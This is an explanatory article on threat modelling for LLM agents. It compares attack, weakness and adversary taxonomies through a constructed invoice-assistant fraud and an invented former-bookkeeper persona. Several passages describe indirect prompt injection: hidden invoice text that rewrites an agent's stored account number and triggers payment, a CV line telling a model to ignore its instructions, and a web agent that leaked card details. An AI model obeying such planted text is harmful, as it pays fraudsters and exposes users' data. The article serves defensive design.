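# Threat modelling and adversary taxonomies for large language model agents

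## Agents, threats and adversaries

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out what can go wrong with a system and what its makers should do about it. Software engineers have practised it since the 1990s. Part of the work is identifying who might attack the system. An adversary, often called a "threat actor" in the security literature, is a person, group or organisation that tries to make a system act against the interests of its owner or users. Designers use an adversary taxonomy to sort possible adversaries into classes.

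Agents built on large language models are a recent and awkward subject for threat modelling. An outsider who cannot log in to such an agent and knows nothing of its code may still be able to steer it by writing something it will read.

### What an LLM agent is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, so that it can choose and carry out actions such as opening a web page or sending an email, often drawing on a memory. The model itself only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, ordinary software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the ways attackers can get into such systems, describes an agent's operation as a cycle of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and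 updating the agent's state. The cycle repeats until the agent meets its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

At any given moment, the model works from a single stretch of text called the context. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls and any documents the agent has opened. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to agent threats from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which is kept in storage and can return to the context weeks later.

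Some tools are part of the agent's own code, while others run on a tool server, a separate program that another company may operate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard interface between the agent, as client, and the tool server, so a developer can connect a new tool without designing a new interface for it. The server also sends a description of each tool, which the model uses to decide which tool to call, so whoever controls the server can add text to the model's context.

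### A constructed example: the invoice assistant

The invoice assistant is a constructed example. A twelve-person joinery firm uses an LLM agent to handle its bills. The bookkeeper gives the agent instructions in a chat window. The agent reads the firm's accounts mailbox, which anyone can email, and opens web pages, mostly suppliers' sites. It keeps a long-term memory of suppliers and their account numbers, which it writes itself from what it has read. To pay a bill, it calls an MCP server that belongs to the maker of the firm's accounting software, and the server passes the payment order to the bank.

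When an ordinary invoice arrives by email, the text of its attachment enters the context, and the assistant looks up the supplier in its memory. If the supplier is there, the assistant pays the account number on record without asking anyone. If the supplier is new, it shows the bookkeeper a confirmation screen first. The firm chose this rule because most of its bills come from the same nine or ten suppliers and the bookkeeper was tired of confirming payments.

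### Why text can turn into a command

Prompt injection, named in 2022, is an attack in which text supplied to a model makes it behave in ways its developer did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the adversary is a user who types the text into the chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the adversary can leave the text where the agent will find it, without interacting with the agent. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

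David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote a post in December 2025 because experienced web developers kept mistaking prompt injection for a form of SQL injection. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. An LLM has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text in its context, instructions and data alike. A warning that the following email is only data becomes part of that text, so it makes the model less likely to obey the email but doesn't rule it out. Training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions has the same limitation. David C concludes that there may never be a complete cure for prompt injection. This is a judgement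 about how present models work, not a proof about every possible model, but designers today have to plan on it.

The post proposes an older idea, the confused deputy, as a better guide. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. On this view, an LLM is an "inherently confusable" deputy, so the safeguards that matter most are ordinary software limits on what it can do. One simple rule is that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to those of that person. Applied strictly to the invoice assistant, the rule would remove the payment tool whenever a supplier's email was open, which is when the firm wants to use it, so most real designs have to use a weaker rule.

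### Trust boundaries, threats and risks

A trust boundary is a line in a design where data or commands pass between parties with different levels of trust. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, recommends drawing the data flows before the trust boundaries, because threats often appear where something crosses a boundary. Dehghantanha stresses two crossings in agents. Designers should treat outside content as hostile when it enters the context, and other software should check the model's output when it reaches a tool, before anything runs.

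The invoice assistant has both, one at the mailbox and browser and the other at the payment server. Its memory is the boundary that a designer will most easily miss. The assistant fills this store from emails that strangers wrote, but the store sits on the firm's own machine, so a diagram of who owns what shows it as safely inside.

W3C defines an asset as something of value to anyone with a stake in the system. The firm's assets include the money in its account, its correspondence, the credentials for the payment server, and the assistant's tendency to do what the firm wants. A threat is something that may happen and would do harm if it did, such as the firm paying a stranger for timber nobody delivered. A vulnerability is a flaw that makes a threat possible, such as a payment rule that relies on memory that the assistant itself writes. W3C defines risk as something uncertain that has an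 impact if it happens, which barely differs from a threat. Security practitioners more often use the word to mean a threat weighed by its likelihood and impact. The difference matters because a team can draw up a sound list of threats even if its estimates of their likelihood are guesses, and W3C accordingly treats scoring as optional.

A threat model is a document that describes a system, the threats to it, the assumptions behind the analysis and the response to each threat. OWASP organises threat modelling around four questions from the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement of principles that practitioners published in 2020. A team asks what it is building, how that could fail or be abused, how to respond to each threat, and whether the analysis has been thorough enough. W3C adds a question about who may use the system or be harmed by it, including people who never chose to use it.

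Teams do best to start threat modelling at design time, before they build or release the system, when it is still easy to change. W3C gives the example of a payment screen on which a merchant shows a customer a price of 10 dollars and later claims that the customer approved 100. A designer who reviews the invoice assistant with that case in mind will ask exactly what the bookkeeper sees before approving a new supplier. If the screen shows a name and an amount but no account number, the designer can add the number by changing one line in the specification. After release, the same fix requires a new version, and some money may already have left the bank.

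### One fraud, filed by attack and effect

Security writers use "taxonomy" for classifications of attacks, weaknesses and adversaries, and readers easily confuse the three. A hypothetical fraud shows how much they differ.

The joinery firm buys timber from a merchant whose bank account number is in the assistant's memory. An email arrives in the merchant's name with an invoice for £4,800 attached. The attachment includes white text on a white background, which says that the merchant has changed banks and tells the assistant to save the new account number and pay today. The assistant saves the number, finds the merchant in its memory and pays without asking. When the real merchant sends an invoice three weeks later, the assistant sends that payment to the fraudster too.

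STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in 1999, sorts threats into six categories by the security property they violate. Its name is an acronym of the categories.

| Category | Property at stake | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A stranger's email carries the timber merchant's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes an account number in the memory |
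| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | The bookkeeper denies approving a payment, and the log cannot settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The assistant emails a customer's correspondence to an outsider |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of huge attachments uses up the month's budget, and bills go unpaid |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A line in an email sets off a payment that its sender had no right to order |

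Under STRIDE, successive steps of the timber fraud count as spoofing, tampering and elevation of privilege, which is useful because each category suggests a different check. But STRIDE has no category for a model treating an attachment as an order, which is what made the fraud work, and covers it only through its effects. OWASP similarly argues that methods of this generation grew out of older vulnerabilities and need extending for AI. MAESTRO is one such extension, and works through an agent's architecture layer by layer.

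*ATLAS* (2026), the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is much finer-grained. It is a public catalogue of attacks on AI from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are the purposes of single steps in an attack, such as gaining initial access or keeping a foothold. Its techniques are ways of carrying out those steps. In ATLAS the timber fraud becomes a sequence of techniques: impersonation of a trusted vendor, indirect prompt injection, poisoning of the agent's memory, and invocation of a tool through the agent. The sequence ends in the tactic called impact, which covers business processes that look fine while benefiting the adversary.

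MITRE also grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised. Impersonation, the oldest technique in the fraud, is the best attested, with a grade of "realised". Indirect injection, memory poisoning and tool invocation have the lower grade of "demonstrated".

ATLAS does not classify adversaries, even though its tactics are purposes. Every entry refers simply to "the adversary", so a criminal gang, a bored student and a former employee who sent the same attachment would all be assigned the same four techniques.

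### The same fraud, filed by weakness

OWASP publishes two lists that developers use as checklists. The third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications came out in August 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a companion list for agents in December 2025.

| No. | LLM applications (2026) | Agentic applications (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
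| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
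| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Hidden context is material such as developer instructions and tool descriptions. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, developers should assume outsiders can discover it. Vectors and embeddings are the numerical form in which many agents index documents and memories for searching. Unbounded consumption means that nothing stops a user from running up costs.

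The lists mix different kinds of problem. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design fault, and misinformation is a bad result that can occur without an attacker. All the entries are meant to show a developer what to fix, and for that purpose the lists work better on the timber fraud than STRIDE or ATLAS. The LLM list covers the fraud under prompt injection and excessive agency, and the agentic list adds memory poisoning and tool misuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives three main causes of excessive agency: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The assistant has all three, and the firm can change each of them. The assistant can rewrite account numbers, its payment tool accepts any account, and it pays known suppliers unsupervised.

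It is less clear how far to trust the order of the entries. OWASP (2026) based the new LLM list on expert opinion and thousands of incidents, but incident counts alone would have left prompt injection, the top entry, out of the ten altogether, Infosecurity Magazine reports. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would look the same if criminals had easier ways to steal. The agentic list has even less public evidence behind it. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that its risks are not theoretical, but they name a particular incident or exploit for only six of the ten.

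Neither list is specific to the joinery firm. Excessive agency ranks third industry-wide, but the bookkeeper cannot tell from that whether anyone is likely to try this fraud on a firm of twelve people, or what an attacker would need to know about the payment rule.

### The same fraud, filed by adversary

A classification of adversaries starts from the person behind the email. Dehghantanha distinguishes five classes, mainly by where the adversary stands in relation to the agent:

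- an external attacker with no special access, who uses the agent or its public channels as anyone could;
- a malicious content provider, who controls something the agent will read;
- a supply-chain attacker, who corrupts a component such as a plugin or a model;
- an insider or developer, with access to settings, secrets or stored documents;
- a compromised service, meaning an outside system on which the agent relies and which someone hostile has taken over.

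The sender of the false invoice fits the class of malicious content provider and, because a mailbox is a public channel, fits "external attacker" nearly as well. The email alone isn't enough to decide between them. If the sender used to keep the firm's books and knew that the assistant pays familiar suppliers without asking, the fraud also closely resembles an insider's, even though the sender no longer has a login. The classes also differ somewhat in kind. A compromised service is a condition of a system, and the adversary is whoever compromised it. The insider class includes honest developers who make mistakes, although they are not adversaries.

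Two adversaries with the same access may differ in what they want and what they can do, so fuller profiles also record an adversary's goal, motivation, tools and needs. Even a detailed description of the adversary does not show which component failed. For example, knowing only that a former bookkeeper had robbed a firm would not reveal that the fault lay in the agent's memory.

The adversary's identity does affect which defence is worth using. Checking that the merchant's email address is genuine would stop a stranger who had copied the merchant's name, but not someone writing from the merchant's real mailbox after breaking into it. Telephoning the merchant on a number the firm already had would catch both, and would take the bookkeeper a few minutes whenever an account number changed.

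## What a profile of an adversary records

An adversary profile is a short description of someone who might attack a system, detailed enough for a designer to act on. Profile schemes use different headings, but most of what they record falls into four fields. The goal is the result the adversary wants, such as a payment or a stolen file, and the motivation is the reason for wanting it. Tools are the skills, software and equipment the adversary can use in the attack. Needs are whatever must be in place for the attack to work, such as access, inside knowledge or a victim's click.

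### What each field changes in a design

An adversary's goal shows a designer which assets to guard. An adversary who wants money from the joinery firm will target the invoice assistant's payment tool and the account numbers in its memory. If the adversary wants the firm's customer list, the designer should look instead at what the assistant can put in an outgoing email.

OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a standard format for exchanging information about attacks, separates an attacker's goal, which is what they are trying to do, from their motivation, which is why. An attacker motivated by personal gain, for example, may have the goal of stealing credit card numbers. The distinction matters because attackers with the same goal but different motivations may give up at different points.

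Suppose two people want the £4,800 from the timber fraud. One is a stranger who sends false invoices to hundreds of small firms, and the other is a former bookkeeper who left the joinery firm after a quarrel. (All the figures are invented.) Tailoring an invoice to this firm costs either of them about £150 in time and risk, and one attempt in ten succeeds, so an attempt brings in £480 on average. The firm then starts telephoning suppliers whenever an account number changes, and the success rate falls to one in a hundred. An attempt now brings in only £48 on average, which doesn't cover the cost, so the stranger moves on to another firm. The bookkeeper also wants to see the firm suffer, and would value that at a further £15,000. A success is therefore worth £19,800 to her and an attempt is worth £198 on average, so she still has reason to try again.

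An adversary who reasons like this keeps trying as long as *p*(*V* + *S*) > *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the money a successful attack brings, *S* is the value of anything else it brings and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Nobody can measure *S* for a real person, and an angry person may not calculate at all. Still, a check that makes strangers choose another target may only slow down someone with a grudge, so the firm also needs a way to limit the loss from a successful attempt, such as a daily cap on payments.

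An adversary's tools determine which obstacles would hinder them. A designer who assumes that attackers write code will harden the payment server but may not harden the mailbox, although indirect prompt injection by email needs no code.

Needs are the field a designer can do most about. The joinery firm can't make a stranger less greedy or take away anyone's laptop, but it can stop account numbers from being changed by email. If an attack has five essential needs, removing any one stops the attack in that form.

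### Intel's library of archetypes

In 2005 the chip maker Intel looked for existing descriptions of adversaries but found none with enough detail. Its risk managers understood even simple words like "spy" in very different ways, and teams kept reopening their definitions halfway through an assessment. News coverage also distorted their priorities by drawing a disproportionate share of the defensive effort to the most publicized attackers. Casey (2007), in *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks*, describes the library Intel built instead. Nearly two dozen senior specialists, some with backgrounds in law enforcement and government security, spent hundreds of hours on it.

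In Intel's library, a "threat agent" is a class of people who can do harm, not an LLM agent. Casey counts 22 of these archetypes, though the paper's tables list only 21. Each has its own combination of values for eight attributes.

| Attribute | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the person means harm | Hostile, non-hostile |
| Access | Position relative to the company | Internal, external |
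| Outcome | What the person hopes to achieve | Theft, business advantage, technical advantage, damage, embarrassment |
| Limits | How far the person will go outside the law | Code of conduct, legal, minor law-breaking, major law-breaking |
| Resources | The scale at which the person works | Individual, club, contest, team, organisation, government |
| Skill level | Training and expertise | None, minimal, operational, adept |
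| Objective | What the person does to the asset | Copy, take, injure, destroy, don't care |
| Visibility | How much the person hides | Overt, covert, clandestine, don't care |

The objective is the action an attacker takes and the outcome is its purpose, so a competitor might copy a design (objective) to gain a technical advantage (outcome). A contest is a short-lived and perhaps anonymous group, such as people racing to break into the same target. Covert attackers hide who they are, while clandestine ones also hide that an attack has happened. A covert thief who targets the invoice assistant empties the account and disappears, and the firm knows by the afternoon. A clandestine thief wants the false payment to pass as an ordinary timber bill for as long as possible, so the firm will find out only if somebody compares payments with deliveries.

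The Mobster archetype, for example, is the manager of an organised crime group. Its attribute table lists external access, theft, major law-breaking, the resources of an organisation, adept skills, taking the asset and covert visibility. The table omits the inside help that, according to Casey's notes, such groups often get by blackmailing employees or planting their own people.

Casey strongly recommends that risk managers choose attributes first and archetypes afterwards. If only someone with internal access could have damaged an asset, risk managers should start with the attribute "internal" and see which archetypes remain. People have preconceptions about names, and a team that starts by asking whether it fears a "terrorist" or a "thief" may overlook less obvious candidates. For the same reason, the library has no "hacker" archetype, though it includes vandals, data miners, government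 spies and several others whom people commonly call hackers.

By Intel's own estimate, the library cut the time for a risk assessment in one manufacturing project by 30 per cent, mainly because participants spent less time arguing about definitions. Casey also expects assessments to become more accurate but offers no measurements of accuracy.

Three of the archetypes describe people who mean no harm. The untrained employee makes mistakes, the reckless employee knowingly skips a safeguard to save time, and the information partner is an outsider who holds the company's data with its consent and protects it badly. Some Intel departments also added "environmental" as a third kind of intent, so that assessors would remember fires, floods and pandemics. Intel's library therefore covers people who could cause a loss, whether or not they are adversaries, and would include a bookkeeper who clicks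 through confirmation screens without reading them.

### Why motivation came later

Intel's team left motivation out of the original attributes because it believed its defences would be the same whether an attacker wanted fame or money. Casey (2015) explains in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* that the team changed its mind once it began using the library in its risk assessments, and added motivation as the ninth attribute.

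Casey found that knowing an attacker's motivation narrows the list of likely targets. Organised criminals mostly take what they can easily turn into cash, while people who want notoriety ignore assets whose loss nobody would notice. Motivation also affects how long an attack lasts. A spy motivated by nationalism may work quietly for years, whereas a vandal looking for excitement attacks hard and soon loses interest. A company can sometimes address the motivation itself, for example by offering a disgruntled employee counselling before they do any harm. Casey also found that colleagues without technical training understand a risk more easily when they hear why someone would want to attack.

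The team started with four motivations and hoped each archetype would fit under one. It ended with ten: accidental, coercion, disgruntlement, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal financial gain, personal satisfaction and unpredictable. Each hostile archetype has one defining motivation and may have others.

The team was surprised by how much an organisation's motivation can differ from that of the people who work for it. A crime group may want to beat its rivals, while the person who types its false invoices wants a wage or is afraid of the boss. According to Casey, the organisation's motivation determines the target, but the individual's directly influences the harmful act that defenders face. Casey suggests this may be why earlier attempts to predict attacks from organisations' motives failed. Coercion can make people whom everyone trusts, including executives,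 act for an attacker. This matters for design because a payment system that exempts the owner's instructions from checks has no defence against someone who is blackmailing the owner.

"Accidental" is an odd entry in this list because a mistake has no motive. Casey broadens "motivation" to include it so that the attribute can also describe the non-hostile archetypes. But the paper's table of assignments covers only 18 archetypes, all hostile, and none has the accidental motivation.

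### Persona non grata

Product designers often invent a typical customer, called a persona, with a name, an age and a few habits, and ask whether that person could use the product. A persona non grata is an invented user the designers don't want. The technique originated at DePaul University, where Cleland-Huang (2014) wrote about it in *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?* Cleland-Huang begins by observing that when a system holds medical or financial data, many teams do only a cursory analysis and write generic security requirements because the need to protect the data seems so obvious.

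*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, gives steps for profiling an adversary as a persona. Analysts first decide what motivates the persona, such as money, revenge or a laugh. They then work out the goals that would satisfy that motivation, including how the persona plans to get away with the attack. Next they list the persona's skills, a heading that also covers assets such as access to infrastructure or friends with the right expertise. Finally, they write misuse cases, which are the sequences of actions that would achieve the goals.

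Mead's example is Mike, who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority while working for a contractor. After leaving the contractor, he applied for a job with the authority, did not get it, and decided to get even with both. His goals are to leak raw sewage into parks and rivers, make the leaks look like malfunctions, and turn the public against both organisations. He knows the control computers, their programs and their radio protocols well, and has access to specialised equipment. In his misuse cases, he steals a computer and radio equipment from the contractor, builds a fake pumping control station, disables the alarms at the real stations and sends them radio commands to release sewage.

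The most useful line in the profile is Mike's goal of making the attack look like a malfunction. It suggests that the authority will send engineers to repair pumps that aren't broken, and that the authority needs a record of which station sent each command. The technique has no heading for an adversary's needs, but the misuse cases show that Mike needs the stolen equipment and pumping stations that obey any transmitter using the right protocol. The designers could try to remove either of these.

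Mike is closely based on Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court convicted over the release of sewage in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, in 2000. This makes the persona credible but makes the technique look easier than it is, because whoever wrote the profile already knew which details would matter. A team writing it in 1999 would have had to pick out the rejected job application and the radio from everything it knew about its contractors.

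### Security Cards

*The Security Cards* (Denning, Friedman and Kohno, 2013) is less directed. It is a brainstorming deck made at the University of Washington, with cards in four dimensions: human impact, which covers what people could lose if someone compromised the system, and the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. Each card has a topic, a photograph, some examples and discussion questions.

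Players work in groups of three to five. They read through the deck, rank the cards in each dimension by how relevant and how risky the topics are for their system, and explain the ranking to one another. Denning and colleagues ask only at the end whether particular attack scenarios or attacker profiles have begun to emerge. Any profile therefore comes out of the discussion, whereas Intel's risk managers choose from finished archetypes.

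The deck is useful because it includes topics that a team wouldn't have listed for itself. Besides money and revenge, the motivations include "access or convenience". At the joinery firm, that card might suggest a joiner who emails the assistant a doctored expenses claim just to get the money this week instead of next month. "Relationships", a card under human impact, is a reminder that the timber fraud could also damage the firm's relationship with its merchant. The resources include "impunity", which fits an adversary the police can't reach. Each dimension also has a card for anything unusual.

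*Threat Modeling*, a survey of twelve methods by Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018), classes the cards as a brainstorming technique, not a formal method, and reports that industry rarely uses them. Mead combined the cards with personas because in trials the cards had led to more types of threat while personas had given more consistent results. In the hybrid method, a team brainstorms with the cards, writes up the resulting personae non gratae, and then discards those who are unlikely or could not realistically attack. Discarding is the risky step with an LLM agent, because a team that had never heard of indirect prompt injection would probably drop a stranger whose only tool was an email account.

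### STIX and its vocabularies

Security teams use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format published by the standards body OASIS, to send one another machine-readable reports of attacks. A "threat actor" in STIX is an actual person, group or organisation that someone believes to be acting with malicious intent, whereas Intel's archetypes are explicitly not individuals. A name is the only compulsory property among those specific to threat actors, because an investigator may know little else.

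For several of the other properties OASIS supplies a vocabulary of recommended values. Its April 2025 draft lists 13 types of actor:

- activist, competitor, crime syndicate, criminal, hacker;
- accidental insider, disgruntled insider;
- nation state, private sector, sensationalist, spy, terrorist, unknown.

"Private sector" means companies that sell attack tools and services, often to clients who choose the targets. The types describe different things about an actor. "Activist" is about motivation, "insider" is about access, and "nation state" is about who gives the orders. OASIS therefore allows an actor to have more than one type.

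The role vocabulary describes an actor's job within an operation. Its seven values are agent, director, independent, infrastructure architect, infrastructure operator, malware author and sponsor. These would help describe a timber fraud in which the person who wrote the hidden instructions sold them without ever learning the joinery firm's name. Sophistication also has seven values, the lowest for people who run tools they don't understand and the highest for states that can plant weaknesses in products during design or manufacture.

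Much of this comes from Intel. In July 2016 Casey offered the library, which by then had 23 classes, to the working group responsible for STIX, in a message archived as OASIS's *Threat actor classification info for today's meeting* (2016). STIX 2.1 uses Intel's ten motivations, with "revenge" in place of "disgruntlement", and defines its resource levels in almost the same words. It also includes Intel's non-hostile people, such as the accidental insider, although OASIS defines threat actors by their malicious intent.

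### How the terms correspond

| Field | Threat Agent Library | Persona non grata | Security Cards | STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Outcome, objective | Goals | No direct equivalent; human impact is closest | Goals, in free text |
| Motivation | Motivation (since 2015) | Motivations | Adversary's motivations | Primary, secondary and personal motivations |
| Tools | Resources, skill level | Skills | Adversary's resources, such as expertise, tools and money | Sophistication, resource level, links to tools and malware |
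| Needs | Access | Access and contacts, under skills; conditions implied by the misuse cases | Inside knowledge, inside capabilities and time, under resources | No field; insider types imply access |
| Outside the four fields | Intent, limits, visibility | Misuse cases | Adversary's methods | Type, role, aliases |

The match is loose in places. Human impact, for instance, describes what victims lose, which may not be what the adversary wanted. The match is weakest in the needs row, because an archetype or an intelligence report describes an adversary apart from any particular target, but what an attack needs depends on the target's design. The designer therefore has to fill in that field for each system.

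### A profile for the invoice assistant

The kind of fraud the joinery firm fears is much older than LLM agents. *Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2014) reprints eight personas that Dave Aucsmith and two colleagues wrote at Microsoft between 1999 and 2003, drawing on FBI data about computer attacks. One is a database administrator who dislikes her employer, sets herself up as a supplier and bills the company for consumables. Another is a professional thief who gets into a doctor's office just before payday, redirects everyone's wages to his own accounts, and afterwards restores the correct details to hide the theft. Both personas need database or programming skills, but someone who can write an email may be able to do much the same through the invoice assistant.

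Denise is a constructed persona. She kept the joinery firm's books two days a week and was working there when the firm started using the assistant. She left in the spring after a dispute over £1,900 of unpaid overtime.

Her goal is a single payment of about £4,800 into an account she controls. She chose that sum because it is normal for a timber bill, and she wants nobody to notice the fraud before the merchant's next invoice arrives. Her motivation is mainly revenge, though she would also like the money. Her tools are a laptop, a new email account, a few old invoices to copy, and a sentence of hidden instructions that she has tested on a public chatbot. Her needs take longer to work out, because that requires tracing the fraud through the system step by step.

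| What the fraud needs | Why Denise can count on it | What the firm could change |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier that the assistant already knows | She used to check the merchant's bills | Nothing, as the firm has to buy timber |
| Payment without confirmation | She was there when the firm set the rule | Ask the bookkeeper whenever an account number differs from the last one paid |
| Memory that an email can alter | She once saw the assistant update a supplier's details by itself | Let only the bookkeeper change account numbers, outside the assistant |
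| An account to receive the money | A relative will lend her one | Have the bank compare the payee's name with the account, if it offers this |
| Time before anyone notices | She knows how often the merchant bills | Email the merchant a notice of every payment |

The third change is the strongest, because it blocks a false account number whatever the email contains. The last takes little effort and would catch the fraud afterwards, when the merchant receives notice of a payment for an invoice it never sent. The notice has to go to an address that the assistant can't edit, or Denise's hidden text could get the assistant to change that too.

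Denise is hard to classify in the existing schemes. Intel's Disgruntled Employee archetype suits her best and includes former employees, but it counts as an insider. Denise has no login, so a team that began by choosing "external access" would miss it. In STIX she is a disgruntled insider with the role "independent", and her primary motivation is revenge. Her sophistication is harder to rate. Her average computer skills match the description of the lowest level, but OASIS says that people at that level cannot launch targeted attacks. People at the next level, "minimal", can't do their own research on a target, but Denise did hers by working at the firm. The scale measures ability with attack software, and knowing the firm's habits may be more useful against an LLM agent.

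Her motivation also makes it unwise to plan only for this fraud. Casey warns that a disgruntled person's actions are very hard to predict and can include sabotage, theft, fraud and public embarrassment. If the firm locks the account numbers, Denise may instead send attachments so large that the assistant uses up its monthly budget. That would earn her nothing, so a profile that listed money as her only motivation would have given no reason to expect it.

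In a company of twelve, everyone would assume a profile like this described a real person. The firm should describe only the job and what the job-holder learns, because the analysis needs nothing more.

### Shostack's warning and the reply

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, reprinted Aucsmith's personas with a warning. At the start of the appendix that contains them, he writes that many projects have failed because models of attackers are hard to create. He hopes his lists will help readers, but his "(cynical) expectation" is that they will help readers "fail faster". Readers can try several ready-made sets, learn what they can and move on, without first spending months creating their own.

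His reasons are practical. A bare list of archetypes soon leads to arguments about what each one can do, such as whether a terrorist with a government sponsor has access to government laboratories. Settling these arguments means turning the archetypes into personas. The design researchers who developed personas insist on basing them on intensive research, including interviews, and few software teams can interview attackers. Customer personas also help designers build features that serve people's goals, but Shostack points out that attackers seldom use features as the designers intended.

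Shostack had objected earlier to the advice to "think like an attacker". Shostack + Friends Blog (2008) compares it to telling people to think like a chef, when most have no idea how a chef plans a menu or cooks a hundred dinners in an hour. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* he accepts that defenders have to pay attention to what real attackers do, but not that they need to "walk a mile in their shoes". Microsoft's *Security Briefs*, a magazine column for developers, also doubts whether people can learn to think like attackers, and advises anyone who starts a threat model from attackers to use a small, standard set of written personas.

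Lists also have gaps that their authors don't notice. Shostack catalogued every serious grouping of attackers he could find for his book. Years later, while reading about children who get around the time limits on their phones, he realised that none of the groupings included children. They also left out other family members and former partners, he writes in *Who Are We Kidding with Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling?*, although these people are a serious danger to some users and very hard to protect against. The joinery firm's bookkeeper may well take a laptop home with the assistant's chat window open, and nothing in Intel's library would lead the firm to consider who else lives there.

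The case for profiles comes mainly from people who use them. Moeckel (2020), in *Attacker-Centric Thinking in Security*, reviewed 32 papers and interviewed 12 managers in security, fraud and risk at a large European bank. Four of them brought up attacker personas. One fraud manager said human representations help "visualise the knowledge we already have". Others used attacker profiles to train staff, or to compare fraudsters' behaviour with that of genuine customers. Two interviewees also valued information about the attacker's determination, which most classifications leave out. Knowing who is behind an attack helped them judge how far the attacker would go, and a bank facing a powerful state might concentrate on limiting the damage.

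The same interviews contain a good deal of support for Shostack. One manager said it is hard to predict the future by thinking like an attacker, and another cared about attackers' techniques but not about who they were. A third said it was very difficult to make exact profiles useful. Moeckel concludes that thinking about attackers works better for long-term strategy than for finding specific threats. The study covers a single bank, which employed Moeckel and has specialists who collect intelligence on criminals. It shows that some practitioners find profiles helpful for explaining and planning, but it doesn't test whether teams with a profile find more threats than teams without one.

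The disagreement is mostly about when to use a profile. Shostack objects to starting from attackers, and the bank's managers mainly use profiles to organise what they have already learned. Denise's profile supports leaving the profile until later. An engineer who had never imagined her could have traced data from the mailbox to the memory and on to the payment server, and noticed that an email can change an account number. But the engineer might have relied on outsiders not knowing the payment rule, which Denise knows. Her profile also gives the firm a reason to keep the daily cap after the strangers have given up.

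## Which adversaries an agent faces

A firm that has profiled only Denise may be unprepared for other adversaries. A designer can look for them with a list of adversary roles, which are classes of adversary defined mainly by their position relative to the agent. Lists made for chatbots are too short, and lists made for agents differ in which roles they include.

### Why agents need more roles than chatbots

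A chatbot's usual adversary is its own user, who tries to make it explain how to build a bomb or repeat private text from its training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues call this person a malicious user in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025). Outsiders have little opportunity to interfere when one user talks to one model, but far more when the model is part of an agent that reads web pages, searches databases and relies on other companies' software. Li and colleagues therefore add the external attacker, who stays out of the conversation and tampers with something the agent depends on.

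In one test, researchers built a website for a fictional refrigerator, with a form that asked for card details, and advertised it in posts on the discussion site Reddit. A commercial web agent that reached the website through a Reddit post gave away private details such as card numbers in all ten trials. When the researchers gave the agent the website's address directly, the attack failed all ten times. An attacker who worked this way would never contact the agent or its user directly, and would mostly be exploiting Reddit's good reputation.

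The agent's user may be the victim or the adversary. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "user-as-adversary" setting, in which the attacker instructs the agent, from an "environment-as-adversary" setting, in which the attacker controls only what the agent observes, such as emails and web pages. In the constructed example of the invoice assistant, the bookkeeper is the victim when a stranger sends a false timber bill, but becomes the adversary by adding a relative as a new supplier and telling the assistant to pay. The confirmation screen doesn't stop that payment, because the bookkeeper is the person who clicks it.

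### The malicious user

A malicious user is a legitimate participant in the conversation who wants more from the agent than that role allows. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a design for controlling what company agents may do, Tallam (2026) gives two typical goals: taking actions beyond the user's authority and obtaining data the user has no right to see. Other malicious users want to use the agent against third parties, for example to post spam. They need only a login, the ability to type requests, and an agent with wider permissions than their own.

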